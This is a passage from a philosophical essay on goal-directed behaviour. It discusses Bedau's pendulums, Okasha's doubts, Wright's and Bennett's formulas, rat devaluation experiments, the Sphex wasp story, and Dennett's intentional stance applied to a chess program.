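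Temperature changes the rubber pendulum's length, but only gravity brings the bob back. This suggests requiring two independent restoring forces, like the kidneys and muscles in Nagel's example. Bedau replies by giving the pendulum a steel bob and putting a magnet underneath. Gravity and magnetism now independently pull the bob towards its resting place, but the pendulum still has no goal.

Perhaps the restoring forces must also be coordinated, as gravity and the magnet are not. Bedau objects that certain complex equilibrium systems, for which he cites another of his papers, would still qualify. He also objects that the condition would exclude the blood, because the kidneys and the muscles each respond only to the water in the blood and are no more coordinated than gravity and magnetism.

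That second objection relies on the faulty physiology, because the kidneys and thirst do work together. The same rise in concentration triggers both, and drinking lowers vasopressin within minutes, before most of the water has reached the blood. The kidneys therefore begin to excrete more water partly because the person has drunk. A coordination requirement fits the real system quite well, so the case against it rests only on the complex systems.

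The next possible requirement, that deflecting forces be independent of restoring forces, excludes every pendulum considered so far, because the two balance in each of them. But it also excludes most systems that really are goal-directed, because a regulator's corrections have to depend on the disturbance. If a runner sweats out a litre of water, for example, the body has to recover about a litre.

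After criticism from Woodfield, Nagel saw the problem and revised the condition so that deflecting and restoring forces must be independent *apart from* the balance that the system itself creates. The Watt governor was meant to illustrate this. Bedau answers that the marble also meets the revised condition, because the structure of the bowl is likewise responsible for the balance. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, nothing pushes the marble back.

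The two cases differ slightly, because a disconnected governor still has arms that can hang at any angle, whereas breaking the bowl removes the restoring force. Nagel could require that both variables still exist after someone takes the system apart. But a marble held between two springs would meet this stricter condition too, because the springs can have any length once they are unhooked. Bedau's conclusion therefore stands, although the shattered bowl is not the best example for it.

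The remaining proposal is that the link between deflecting and restoring forces must not be simple and direct. To refute it, Bedau designs a pendulum with a steel bob that hangs by a rubber band from a balloon, above an electromagnet. The whole device hangs from the bob of a second pendulum in a sealed chamber without gravity. A generator at a distant waterfall powers the magnet. The temperature in the chamber, and so the length of the rubber band, depends on how many vehicles are on the Golden Gate Bridge. The causes of this pendulum's motion are neither simple nor direct, but it has no more of a goal than the pendulum in a clock.

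The chamber has no part that works like the governor, measuring how far the bob is from its resting place and using the result to control the magnet. The vehicles on the bridge affect the bob, but its position has no effect on them or the waterfall. In the steam engine, the spread of the governor's arms depends on the engine's speed, and a small movement of the valve controls the power of the steam. A mechanic could also reverse the linkage, as with the torpedo's wires, and the engine would race.

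Requiring negative feedback of this kind would apparently sort all these cases correctly, including the blood and the governor but excluding the marble and all the pendulums. Garson also remarks that it is hard to exclude the marble without putting a particular mechanism, such as negative feedback, into the definition. He reports David Hull's objection that a flexible system need not depend on a single feedback loop, but a definition could allow for several.

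Bedau mentions definitions based on feedback only in a note, where he says that analogous conclusions apply to them. His pendulum examples don't establish that. He needs an example of a system with genuine feedback that nobody would call goal-directed, and his own theory suggests where to look for one.

### Whether the behaviour has to be good for something

Bedau thinks the search for a more complicated condition was a mistake. On his account, an equilibrium system is not goal-directed when its behaviour has no value to anyone or anything. A woodpecker feeds itself by hunting for grubs, a governor helps the people who use the engine, and a mammal benefits from a steady temperature. But water flowing downhill, a marble in a bowl and a pendulum coming to rest need not benefit anyone.

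A river may water a farmer's crops, but Bedau isn't committed to saying that such a river has a goal, because he offers value only as a necessary condition. He says that value must play a suitable role, and leaves the details to other papers. One suggestion, which Garson attributes to the biologist Francisco Ayala, is that a feature of a system is teleological if it is useful to the system and its usefulness explains why it is there. A river does not flow because it helps the crops. But if the farmer digs a channel to water them, the benefit helps explain why there is water in the channel, and the flow is then part of something the farmer is trying to do.

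Bedau's main evidence is an imaginary creature whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl. The creature keeps its balance as long as the marble stays at the bottom. The organ has a function, and it belongs to a goal-directed system comparable to the one that regulates body temperature. A second example is people who use a marble in a bowl to test whether a surface is stable. In both cases the marble obeys the same physical laws as any other marble in a bowl, so Bedau concludes that the value of its behaviour makes the difference.

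He considers the objection that the complexity of the larger system around the marble alone makes the difference. He replies that a solar system with many planets, moons and comets could also contain a simple equilibrium system, and neither would have a goal.

This reply doesn't separate value from feedback, because a solar system has neither and the creature has both. When the creature leans over, the marble presses on one side of the organ, and the creature presumably senses this and uses its muscles to straighten up. Without some connection like this, the organ would be useless. The marble has only acquired a function, and the goal of staying upright belongs to the creature.

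Shrimps have a real organ of this kind, a small chamber where grains of sand rest on sensitive hairs. They lose the grains when they moult and have to collect new ones. In 1893 the Austrian physiologist Alois Kreidl gave moulting shrimps iron filings instead of sand. When he held a magnet above them, it pulled the filings upwards, and the shrimps turned over and swam on their backs.

A shrimp swimming upside down is presumably worse off, though its feedback is working perfectly. On Bedau's account, its goal is to be upright, because that is good for it, and the magnet has made it fail. This is surely a better description than one based on behaviour alone, which might lead one to say that its goal is to keep the grains pressed against the usual hairs and that it has succeeded. A real advantage of Bedau's account is that value helps to settle which of two end states is the goal, and explains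 why a thermostat that holds a house at 35°C has gone wrong.

Some harmful behaviour reaches its goal. Antifreeze tastes sweet and is poisonous to dogs. A dog that smells some in a garage may push open a door to get to it. The dog is obviously trying to reach the antifreeze, but drinking it may kill the dog. Bedau allows for such cases in a note, where he says that a goal-directed system's behaviour need not actually be valuable, as long as an appropriate person believed or intended it to be. If we extend this to animals, the dog qualifies because it takes the antifreeze for something good to drink.

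That answer works less well for bacteria, which swim towards some chemicals that resemble food but that they cannot digest, because a bacterium presumably doesn't believe that anything is good. One could say instead that swimming towards chemicals of this sort usually helps it. But Garson, discussing functions, cites Ruth Millikan's point that what usually happens is a poor guide to what something is for, since hardly any sperm fertilise an egg.

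A better reply is that bacteria that swam towards such chemicals in the past often found food, which helps to explain why their descendants still do it. The same reply excludes lucky accidents, such as a heartbeat's sound alerting a doctor to a disease. Garson reports that Bedau considered a theory of biological teleology that combines past benefit with value, but did not fully endorse it. The reason is that natural selection explains a trait by its effect on survival and reproduction, and adding that this effect is also good for the creature does not improve the explanation.

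Machines that benefit nobody raise a similar problem. If the owner of a remote house dies, the thermostat may keep the empty rooms at 20°C until the fuel runs out. Bedau can fairly reply that the owner intended the heating to be useful, but this concedes to Taylor that a machine has its goal only because of what people want. On this view, an exact copy of the thermostat that formed by chance would heat the house in the same way but have no goal.

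Something close to such a machine once formed naturally. About two billion years ago, at Oklo in what is now Gabon, groundwater seeped into rich uranium ore and slowed the neutrons enough to start a nuclear chain reaction. The heat drove off the water, which stopped the reaction. Once the rock had cooled, the water returned and the reaction began again. The deposit regulated itself this way for hundreds of thousands of years, using its own store of energy, without benefiting anyone.

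Few people would say that the ore had a goal, so this case seems to favour Bedau over a feedback definition. A defender of feedback can answer that nothing at Oklo measured the heat or sent a signal. The reaction required water, and the heat removed it. On this view, the deposit is more like the U-tube than the Watt governor. The answer is plausible, but it requires a definition of "feedback" strict enough to exclude Oklo, and it is not obvious that the governor's metal arms carry a signal in any sense that steam does not.

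Bedau's account also needs an explanation of which things can benefit. For Bedau, something is good for a thing only if it promotes the thing's own interests. Water is good for a plant in this sense, although the plant takes no interest in it. The whirlpool in a draining bath also needs a constant supply of water, but the water isn't good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool has no interests. Bedau admits that a theory of value would have to explain this difference, but he does not supply one.

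The most natural explanation of why a plant has interests and a whirlpool has none is that the plant strives to stay alive and the whirlpool doesn't strive for anything. This is circular if interests are also used to explain goals. Bedau replies that a theory of teleology can be based on value without basing value on natural ends, and that even if the two ideas depend on each other, they may still be informative together. That may be true, but it would not help someone who wanted to know why a river has no goal. They would be told that the river's flow is not good for it, and that this is because it has no goal.

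### Okasha's doubt about a natural kind

Okasha questions an assumption behind the search for a definition. Nagel and Mayr assumed they knew which processes were goal-directed, apart from a few hard cases, and tested their definitions against these judgements. They also assumed that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class whose members belong together in nature and not merely in our descriptions. This is a fair reading of Nagel's 1977 lectures, though Nagel's earlier book left open whether the distinction always has an objective basis.

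Okasha gives three reasons for doubt. First, biologists in general seldom use the term "goal-directed", though neuroscientists and psychologists do, whereas "function" appears throughout biology. Second, the processes usually listed as goal-directed are very different from one another. A tadpole turns into a frog, a salamander regrows a leg and a salmon finds its home stream, and each needs its own explanation. Third, psychological studies suggest that people tend to see purposes where there are none, and philosophers and scientists may share this tendency.

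He suggests that these processes may be alike mainly in the impression they give us. A foraging animal looks as if it is consciously pursuing a goal, and the regulation of the blood looks as if someone with a goal designed it. A marble in a bowl gives neither impression. If this is right, no condition on forces or variables will distinguish the blood from the marble, because the difference depends partly on the people judging them.

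Okasha seems to overstate the differences when he says that understanding one of these processes does nothing to help us understand the others. A thirsty person stops drinking within minutes, long before most of the water has reached the blood. If thirst lasted until the blood returned to normal, the person would drink far too much, for the same reason that a torpedo swings past its target when its corrections come late. So what engineers know about delays helps explain drinking. Systems with feedback do have something in common, but they are a narrower class than the one Nagel and Mayr had in mind, and the growth of a tadpole may not belong to it.

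Human action is hard to capture in any definition based on behaviour. As Okasha points out, people often pursue a goal briefly and then drop it, so they are not always persistent. He thinks philosophers count human actions as goal-directed because the agent has the goal in mind. He therefore thinks the best hope of finding a natural kind is to look for an inner state that represents the goal and helps to produce the behaviour. The representation need not be conscious, and a system could use it the way a cruise control uses its stored speed.

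The blood may not pass this test. When it becomes more concentrated, certain brain cells shrink and send signals faster. The normal concentration may be just the level at which the body's gains and losses of water balance. Nothing in the brain would have to represent that level, just as no part of a Watt governor represents 60 turns a minute. In that case, the textbook example of a goal-directed process would fail the test along with the marble. Okasha leaves it open whether inner representations can account for physiological processes. If they pick out the wrong class, he thinks we should conclude that the things philosophers have called goal-directed are not a natural kind.

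## A rat pressing a lever and a wasp repeating its routine

A homing torpedo keeps pushing against a steel net, while a frog under a jar turns away from the surface and gets out. Perhaps the difference is that the frog turns because turning leads to air, whereas the clear passage under the net does not affect what the torpedo does. On this proposal, an act is goal-directed when it occurs because it tends to bring about its result.

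The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor (not the Richard Taylor who criticised the founders of cybernetics) worked out a version of it in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). For Taylor, a teleological law states that an event occurs whenever the state of the system and its surroundings makes that event necessary for reaching the end. A rat, for example, presses a lever because it has to press it to eat. That requirement already holds before the rat moves, so the explanation doesn't rely on a future meal.

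"Requires" is too strict, because a rat with two levers that each deliver food may press the left one in order to eat, even though it doesn't have to. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, instead defines goals by what an act would bring about. He calls an animal A/G if, given how it is built and where it is placed, doing A soon would get it to G shortly afterwards. A rat beside a working lever is press/eat, and a rat below a shelf of cheese is climb/eat. An animal has G as its goal if, for any A it is physically able to do, it reliably does A whenever it is A/G.

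Bennett points out that no real animal obeys this rule. He could decide to feed an animal only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. The animal could then eat by doing so, but it would go hungry unless it somehow found out about the arrangement. Bennett therefore changes the rule so that the animal does A whenever it has the information that A would bring G. He calls having such information "registration", and he thinks belief is one kind of registration.

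Larry Wright, whose plankton served to separate goals from functions, gave a shorter formula in his 1976 book. Trusted (1987), in *Teleological Explanations*, sets it out. S does B for the sake of G if and only if

1. B tends to bring about G, and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

"Tends" leaves room for failure, as when a frog searches under a jar that stands flat on the bottom.

### Applying the formula to water

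Flowing downhill tends to bring water to the sea, so a river meets Wright's condition 1. It fails condition 2 because what lies further down doesn't influence the water, as with the hollow near the cliff. Suppose a mountain stream splits at a boulder, with one branch running to the sea and the other to a salt flat, where the water evaporates. If engineers swapped the two destinations far below the boulder, the water would still divide at the boulder as before.

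Aristotle's example of rain fails in the same way. In *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, Lombrozo and Carey used Wright's analysis as a starting point for five experiments on how people judge functional explanations. One of their examples of a plainly unwarranted explanation is that rain exists so that plants can grow.

In one harder case, water seems to meet both conditions. Koons (1998), in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, describes a channel that fast-flowing water keeps free of silt. If the silt became too coarse for the current to shift, the channel would fill up and the flow would slow down. The water therefore flows fast partly because flowing fast keeps the channel clear. Similarly, ice in a crack in a rock holds the crack open, which leaves room for the ice to remain there.

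According to Koons, Woodfield would say that streams and ice have no welfare for anything to serve. This is close to Bedau's view and, like it, still has to explain why a stream has no welfare. Koons himself answers that an organism, unlike a stream, has many such self-supporting features that mostly help one another, and that this harmony helps explain why organisms of its kind exist.

Bennett's rule gives a simpler answer, because it covers any act that would bring about the end. Imagine a dredger that clears the channel only when the current is slow. Slow flow would now keep the channel clear better than fast flow, but the water would not slow down. The current does one thing, which happens to preserve the conditions for doing it. A hungry rat, by contrast, will press a lever if pressing gets it food, and will climb if the food is on a shelf.

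### Whether such laws can be basic

Charles Taylor argued that some behaviour fits teleological laws and, more boldly, that these laws might be basic, meaning that they would not follow from any deeper laws about mechanism. He thought philosophers had ruled this out in advance because they assumed a principle he called atomism, which requires that each thing mentioned in a law can be described without reference to the others. The description "a state in which eating requires a press" fails this requirement because it mentions both the act and its result.

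Taylor thought that atomism was only an assumption, and that research had to determine whether animal behaviour fits it. He thought the same of Aristotle's physics, in which bodies have natural movements. The idea of such movements was not absurd, but a physics based on it explained what bodies do very badly.

The physiologist Denis Noble replied to Taylor in the journal *Analysis* in 1967, and he looks back on the exchange in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* (Noble 2022). He objected that Taylor seemed to need a gap between behaviour and the nervous system. If the laws of behaviour don't follow from the laws of nerves, then apparently two animals could behave differently without differing in any nerve. As a physiologist, Noble found this hard to accept.

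Taylor answered that there need be no gap. Suppose that a rat gets food by pressing a lever on one day, pulling a chain on another and climbing to a shelf on a third. Each act has its own event in the rat's nerves. But someone who looked only at the nervous events might find no order in them, whereas the acts have an obvious pattern, since each was a way to get food. Only the description of behaviour would then explain anything.

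Noble countered that this made the dispute conceptual rather than empirical. Both men now accepted that every act has its cause in the nerves, so they disagreed only about what should count as an explanation. He still regards this as an important clarification. It seems to weaken Taylor's original claim, because a law that depends on a different mechanism each time it holds is not basic in the way a law of physics might be.

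Experiments are still needed to find out whether the nervous events are disordered. Bennett made this the test of whether to use a teleological rule. He thought such a rule was worth using when it covers a class of events that no single mechanical rule covers, but that "mechanism wins" when one mechanical rule covers the same class.

*Folk-Psychological Explanations* gives the example of a thermostat that keeps a room close to 68°F. Its switch closes whenever the temperature falls to 66°F and opens whenever it rises to 70°F. This rule covers all the thermostat's behaviour without mentioning 68°F, though one could also say that the thermostat does what it can to keep the room at that temperature. The paper treats a chameleon that flicks its tongue at a fly in much the same way. If one simple mechanism links the fly's position to the tongue's movement, people will say "so that's all it was",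 and the paper holds that they will be right. By contrast, the paper expresses doubt that any one mechanism could explain the behaviour of an animal that digs, climbs, swims and keeps still to get food.

The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies might still be trying to catch them. Bennett replied that the creature passes his test if many different sights and sounds lead to the same movement. If a single kind of stimulus always produces a single kind of movement, he sees no strong reason to say it is trying to do anything. The simple torpedo, which turns towards the louder side and does nothing else, would then hardly count as having a goal. Bennett allows for intermediate cases because the number of mechanisms is a matter of degree.

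The philosopher Donald Davidson took Bennett to mean that an animal would lose its goals when someone discovered a single mechanism, much as Russell had suggested. Bennett answered that it matters whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone has found it.

### Spoiling the food

A hungry rat in a small box presses a lever, and a food pellet drops into a tray. After some practice, the rat presses hundreds of times an hour. It seems to press because pressing brings food, but for much of the twentieth century psychologists took another explanation seriously. Each pellet may simply have strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing. The food would then have built the link without becoming part of what the rat learned, and the sight of the lever would trigger pressing automatically, like a reflex.

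Both explanations predict that the rat will press the lever, so watching it press can't show which is right. Their predictions differ if the rat stops wanting the food. It should lose interest in the lever if it was pressing to get pellets, but press as before if it has only a link between lever and movement, because that link is unchanged.

Adams and Dickinson tested this in two experiments at Cambridge, reported in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981). Their method, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, has three stages.

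1. Hungry rats learn to press a lever for one kind of food. They also receive another kind, which arrives whether or not they press.
2. With no opportunity to press, the rats eat one of the foods and then become ill from an injection, which gives them an aversion to it. For some rats the experimenters spoil the food that came from the lever, and for others the free food.
3. The rats get the lever back, but it no longer delivers anything.

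Rats that had developed an aversion to the food they earned by pressing the lever pressed less than rats that had developed an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food from the experiment, so general misery cannot explain the difference, which depended on whether pressing had earned the food they now disliked.

The final test leaves out the food because it would prove little otherwise. If the lever still delivered pellets, the rat would press, find something disgusting in the tray, and learn from that to stop, which even an animal with no idea of what pressing brings could do. When no food arrives, the rat can respond to the change in the pellets only by combining two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are now bad. All the rats eventually stop pressing an empty lever, so experimenters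 compare how much the groups press before they stop.

Eating its fill of a food can put a rat off it, just as illness can. Suppose a rat learns to press one lever for pellets and another for sugar solution, then eats its fill of pellets just before the test. A healthy rat will mostly avoid the pellet lever and keep pressing the other. It is equally tired and hungry at both levers, so its choice is hard to explain except by its knowledge of which lever brings which food.

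In *Motivational control after extended instrumental training*, Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed that reducing rats' hunger had no detectable effect on how much they pressed a lever for food pellets unless they had already eaten the pellets when they were not hungry. Apparently a rat has to discover that pellets are less enjoyable on a full stomach before this affects what it does to get them. So a well-fed rat that goes on pressing isn't necessarily acting without regard to the result. It may still expect the pellets to be as good as they were when it was hungry.

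### Breaking the connection

Devaluation changes how much the rat wants the food. A contingency test keeps the food the same but changes whether pressing the lever produces it. Okasha describes two criteria for goal-directed action, later set out by Anthony Dickinson, that correspond to these tests. The action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, and to the causal connection between the two.

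An experimenter can break the connection between pressing and food by also giving food when the rat doesn't press. Suppose a rat has a 1 in 20 chance of a pellet in each second that it presses, and no chance in other seconds. A rat that presses in 600 of the 3,600 seconds in an hour gets about 30 pellets, and a rat that never presses gets none. If the experimenter then makes the chance 1 in 20 in every second, a rat gets about 180 pellets an hour whether or not it presses.

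Psychologists measure the connection by a difference between two probabilities:

ΔP = (chance of food with a press) − (chance of food without a press)

Giving the rat free pellets reduces the difference between the chance of a pellet with a press and the chance without one from 0.05 − 0 = 0.05 to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. Rats then press much less, even though food follows a press as often as before. If food merely strengthened whatever movement came just before it, they should go on pressing. They might press less because they are fuller or busier at the food tray, so experimenters compare them with rats that get free food of a different kind. That food fills a rat just as well, but pressing remains the only way to get the original pellets, and these rats reduce their pressing less.

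Another way is to reverse the connection. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put hungry chicks in an alley with a food cup that moved in the same direction as the chick, at twice the speed. Running 10 cm towards the cup therefore left it 10 cm further away, and walking 10 cm away from it brought it 10 cm closer. The chicks kept running after the food and did not learn to walk away from it.

Dickinson's second criterion suggests that a chick running towards food has no goal. Okasha thinks this criterion asks too much, because an animal could want food, believe it is over there and go to it without being able to learn any new connection that an experimenter invents. He prefers a vaguer standard, which counts behaviour as goal-directed if it is so flexible and intelligent-seeming that no explanation without beliefs and desires is feasible. His objection seems reasonable in the chicks' case, because having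 to walk away from food to reach it would puzzle most animals. But his standard relies more on the observer's judgement, which Dickinson's criteria were meant to reduce.

Both standards are much stricter than Nagel's or Mayr's. An insect's flight towards a light is goal-directed by Mayr's definition, but researchers who study animal minds use it as an example of mere instinct. They reserve "goal-directed" for acts that come from something like a belief and a desire.

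### How a press becomes a habit

In 1982 Adams reported that practice could change the outcome of the devaluation test. Some of his rats earned food with 100 presses and others with 500 before he gave them an aversion to it. The aversion reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses, as in the earlier experiments, but after 500, rats that now disliked the food pressed about as much as rats that still liked it.

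Psychologists call this kind of pressing a habit. An everyday equivalent is flicking a light switch during a power cut, even though you know the power is out.

The reward schedule matters as well as the amount of practice. On a ratio schedule, each press has the same chance of bringing food, so pressing faster brings more food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it, so pressing faster brings very little extra food. The table assumes a 1 in 20 chance of food per press on the ratio schedule, and an average wait of a minute after each pellet on the interval schedule.

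| Presses per minute | Pellets per hour, ratio schedule | Pellets per hour, interval schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | about 55 |
| 40 | 120 | about 59 |

Dickinson and his colleagues found in 1983 that devaluation had less effect on rats trained on interval schedules. Dickinson proposed that a rat remains sensitive to the result as long as it experiences a connection between how much it presses and how much food it gets. This could also explain the effect of practice. A newly trained rat presses in bursts with pauses between them, and gets more food when it presses more, but a practised rat presses so steadily that it rarely finds out what a different rate would bring.

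Adams's result has held up only in part, even in rats. Dickinson and colleagues trained rats for longer than usual and then let them eat the pellets when they were not hungry. In two experiments, this experience did not affect the rats' later pressing, as one would expect of a habit. In a final experiment, the rats ate more of the pellets while not hungry, and this did affect their later pressing. Some of the apparent habits may therefore have come from too weak a test. This is a general risk in this research, because experimenters infer a habit from finding no difference between two groups, and that result can have many other causes.

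Having a choice also seems to prevent habits. Kosaki and Dickinson reported in 2010 that rats with one lever became insensitive to devaluation after long training, while rats trained to perform two actions for two different foods did not.

The evidence from people is weaker still. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty found in 2009 that several days of practice made people keep responding for a snack even after they had eaten their fill of it. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and her colleagues reported five attempts to produce habits in the laboratory, and longer training did not have the expected effect in any of them. In 2022 Eva Pool and her colleagues published the results of a preregistered experiment run jointly by four laboratories, and they too found no overall effect of the amount of training. A rat with one lever and one food can probably come to press the lever whether or not it wants the food,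 but it would be rash to conclude that any action becomes a habit with enough repetition.

### Identical presses

On the last day of training, a rat that presses a lever for food and a rat that presses it from habit may behave identically. They differ in what they would do if the food went bad, so watching a film of the training wouldn't reveal the difference.

This is awkward for anyone who wants to infer goals directly from behaviour, though less so for Braithwaite, whose variancy already included circumstances that never arise. But the circumstances he listed were mostly obstacles, and both rats may handle those equally well. If the experimenter moved the lever to the other wall, the rat with the habit might well walk over and press it there, so the experimenter has to change the result to tell the rats apart.

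The two rats also show that condition 2 of Wright's formula is ambiguous. In one sense, the rat with the habit does press because pressing tends to bring food, since it would not be pressing now if pressing had not brought food 500 times before. Koons reports that Ruth Millikan wanted to rewrite the condition so that it requires an act to occur because *earlier* acts of the same kind brought about the result. She couldn't see how a truth about the present act's results could cause the act. Wright rejected the change, and Koons defends him by arguing that "pressing brings food" is a standing fact about how the world works, which can help to cause things at any time.

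In Millikan's wording, the habitual press is for the sake of food, even when the rat would refuse the food. Bringing food is surely the habit's function, but it doesn't seem to be the rat's goal, for the same reason that the person in the dark kitchen isn't trying to get light. Bennett's rule fits the experiments better because it makes the act depend on information the animal has now. That information also solves Millikan's puzzle, since it exists before the act and can cause it in the ordinary way.

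A habitual press may still have a goal. If a rat with a sore right paw pressed with its left, or used its nose, we could reasonably say that it was trying to get the lever down. Long practice would then have left it with a smaller, more immediate goal than getting food.

### The wasp at her burrow

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and drags it to her burrow as food for her young. She leaves the cricket at the entrance, goes in alone, comes out and pulls it inside. In the popular story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches away while she is in the burrow. The wasp drags it back to the entrance and goes in again without it, and she does the same every time the experimenter moves it, as many as forty times.

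The American engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in a 1963 book about the brain and compared the wasp's behaviour to subroutines stored in a computer. Douglas Hofstadter, who coined the word "sphexish" for mindless behaviour that looks intelligent, and Daniel Dennett helped make the story a standard example in cognitive science. *The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces it back to the French naturalist Henri Fabre and shows that it was misleading from the start.

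Fabre did move one wasp's cricket forty times, and other wasps in that colony were just as stubborn. But in another colony of the same species, the wasps were fooled two or three times and then seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in. The next day, in a third place, he found another stubborn group. Fabre decided that the stubborn wasps were normal and the others an exception. Keijzer points out that Fabre gave no reason for this conclusion, and that it suited his belief that God had given each species fixed instincts.

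Others have since repeated the test, among them Gerard Baerends, Walter Teschner, Jane Brockmann and the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham. They used different species of wasp, and the wasps varied in how they dealt with the moved prey, which in some cases was a grasshopper or caterpillar.

| Observer | Wasps | What they did when the prey kept moving |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre (1879) | Yellow-winged *Sphex*, two colonies | Repeated the visit every time, up to 40 times |
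| Fabre (1879) | The same species, another colony | Dragged the prey straight in, in some cases after two or three repeats |
| The Peckhams (1900) | One American *Sphex* | Dragged it straight in after four repeats on two days and seven on another |
| Baerends (1941) | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Dragged it straight in after up to 20 repeats |
| Teschner (1959) | *Ammophila sabulosa* | Dropped the routine after three or four repeats at most |
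| Brockmann (1985) | 31 great golden diggers | 12 repeated it all 15 times, 10 dragged the prey straight in, 5 gave up and 4 did not finish for other reasons |

Wooldridge could have known some of this. He apparently took the story from *The Science of Life*, by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells. The paragraph that tells it ends with the Peckhams' wasp, which did drag her prey straight in. Wooldridge left out that sentence and Fabre's name, which made the story hard for his readers to check.

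The visit is also useful to the wasp. Some wasps enter the burrow head first and turn round inside so that they can come out facing the prey, and Teschner noticed that these wasps use the "superfluous" visit to get into position. Brockmann thought that the repetition was almost certainly adaptive, because prey that a wasp pulls in carelessly can get stuck. On sandy slopes, caterpillars often slide away even when no experimenter moves them. One of Teschner's wasps lost her caterpillar six times as she turned round. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle instead of the front, hauled it above the hole, and held it back with her legs while she turned.

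This doesn't make the wasps very clever. Twelve of Brockmann's 31 repeated the whole routine fifteen times instead of taking the prey straight in, as a person would if their shopping kept disappearing from the doorstep. When she retested fourteen wasps, four still kept repeating the routine.

### Losing a purpose or having a narrower one

People usually conclude from the story that the wasp is a machine whose behaviour only seemed purposive. This follows only if an act has a purpose just when the animal would also do whatever else served that purpose. No animal could meet this standard, as Bennett showed with his imaginary reward for lying down and standing up three times. Rats that have mastered a maze can get lost when someone folds down its walls, but nobody concludes that they were not after the food.

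Baerends and his wife replaced the burrows of some wasps with plaster nests, so that they could look inside and change the number of caterpillars. A wasp of this species looks after several nests at once and visits each of them without prey before bringing more. How many caterpillars she then brings depends on how far the larva has grown and how much food is left, and a single visit can affect what she does for the rest of that day and even the next. So she responds to the supply she finds, rather as a rat that has not yet formed a habit responds to the value of a pellet, and doesn't bring food merely because she brought some before.

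Someone could object that a simple rule, such as "fetch more when the nest is low", would produce this behaviour, and that Bennett's test would then exclude the wasp along with the thermostat. The objection has some force because simple rules can imitate planning very well. Okasha describes *Portia*, a hunting spider that takes long detours to reach its prey and loses sight of it on the way. The spider seems to study the ground and choose a route in advance. Experiments show that it moves only according to whether it can see horizontal lines, which generally leads it along the most direct path.

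The discovery about *Portia* shows that the spider has no plan, but it may still be going after the prey, since it sets out when there is something to catch. Bennett would say that if a single rule explains the behaviour, the goal adds nothing to the explanation, and he may be right if the rule covers all of the spider's hunting. But a rule for the detour does not cover the stalking and the leap, and it would take many rules to explain how the wasp hunts, stings and carries its prey, and digs and stocks its nest. These activities have a common result, which is that they get food to a larva.

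Limited flexibility therefore seems to narrow an animal's purpose more often than it removes it. It can limit the circumstances in which the animal succeeds, and it can also make its goal more immediate, as habit may do when it leaves a rat trying to get the lever down. The stubborn wasps probably have a more immediate goal too. Brockmann put their prey in fifteen places, up to 8 cm from the entrance and in four directions, and each time they found it and carried it back to the entrance.

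## A computer playing chess

A chess program may give up its queen to force checkmate four moves later. The torpedo at the steel net can't do anything like this, because it never turns away from the louder side. The engineers who write a chess program know how it works, yet people who play against it say it wants to win, and they choose their moves accordingly. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, started from this practice. He asked what someone has to know to predict the machine's next move, and distinguished three methods, which he called stances.

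### One move predicted in three ways

Suppose the computer has only a king on g8 and pawns on f7, g7 and h6. Its opponent, who has a rook and a distant king, moves the rook to d8, giving check along the back row. The king can't stay on that row, because the rook controls all of it. The computer's own pawns occupy two of the three squares in front of the king, so the only legal move is to the third, h7.

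To predict the computer's move using the physical stance, one applies the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. One would need to know the voltage at every transistor, of which a modern processor has billions, and trace the effects of the opponent's keystroke through the circuits until certain dots light up on the screen. Dennett called this "a pointless and herculean labor", though it would work in principle.

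From the design stance, one assumes that each part does its job, then traces the program's steps. One step lists the king's moves, another removes those that leave it in check, and a third scores whatever remains. Here only one move remains, so the scores don't matter. What the chips are made of doesn't matter either. Similarly, almost anyone can tell from the dial when an alarm clock will ring, without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery.

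Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as a rational agent that has information about the board and wants to win, and so predicts that it will make the best move available.

| Stance | What the predictor has to know | What can upset the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | The state of the circuits, the keystroke and the laws of physics | A mistake in the measurements or the calculation |
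| Design | The program | A broken part |
| Intentional | The rules of chess, the position and the aim of winning | A broken part or a badly written program |

A forced move barely tests the intentional stance, because anyone who knows that the machine obeys the rules can predict h7 without supposing that it wants anything. If the computer also has a queen on b4, it has a second legal move. It can block the check by moving the queen to f8, where the rook will take it and the king will take the rook, so the computer exchanges a queen for a rook. Predicting its choice from the design stance requires following the program as it scores both moves and the replies to them, which may involve thousands of positions. Someone who assumes that the machine wants to win can predict h7 in a few seconds.

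Most positions have no single best move. Dennett admitted that his predictions would depend on what he took the computer to know, including whether it knew that he couldn't see four moves ahead. They would also fail if he was worse than the computer at finding good moves, which is now normal because the best programs beat every human player. As with the frog in the garden, the end is easier to predict than the route. A grandmaster often can't say which move such a program will make, but can say with great confidence that it will win.

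Using one stance doesn't rule out the others. An opponent takes the intentional stance, a programmer who wants to improve the machine takes the design stance, and a technician who finds water in the case takes the physical stance.

### From a lectern to a chess program

In 1971 Dennett said that something is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain or predict its behaviour, and that it need not really have beliefs and desires to count as one. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) went further and held that any system whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively by using the intentional stance is a believer in the fullest sense.

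For Dennett, a system has goals if treating it as rational predicts its behaviour reliably and improves on the simpler stances. The second condition comes from his discussion of the lectern he was speaking from. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. We would then predict that it will stay put, and it does. If reliable prediction were enough, the lectern would have a goal, and so would everything else. Dennett excludes it because we already knew it would stay put and chose its beliefs and desires to fit.

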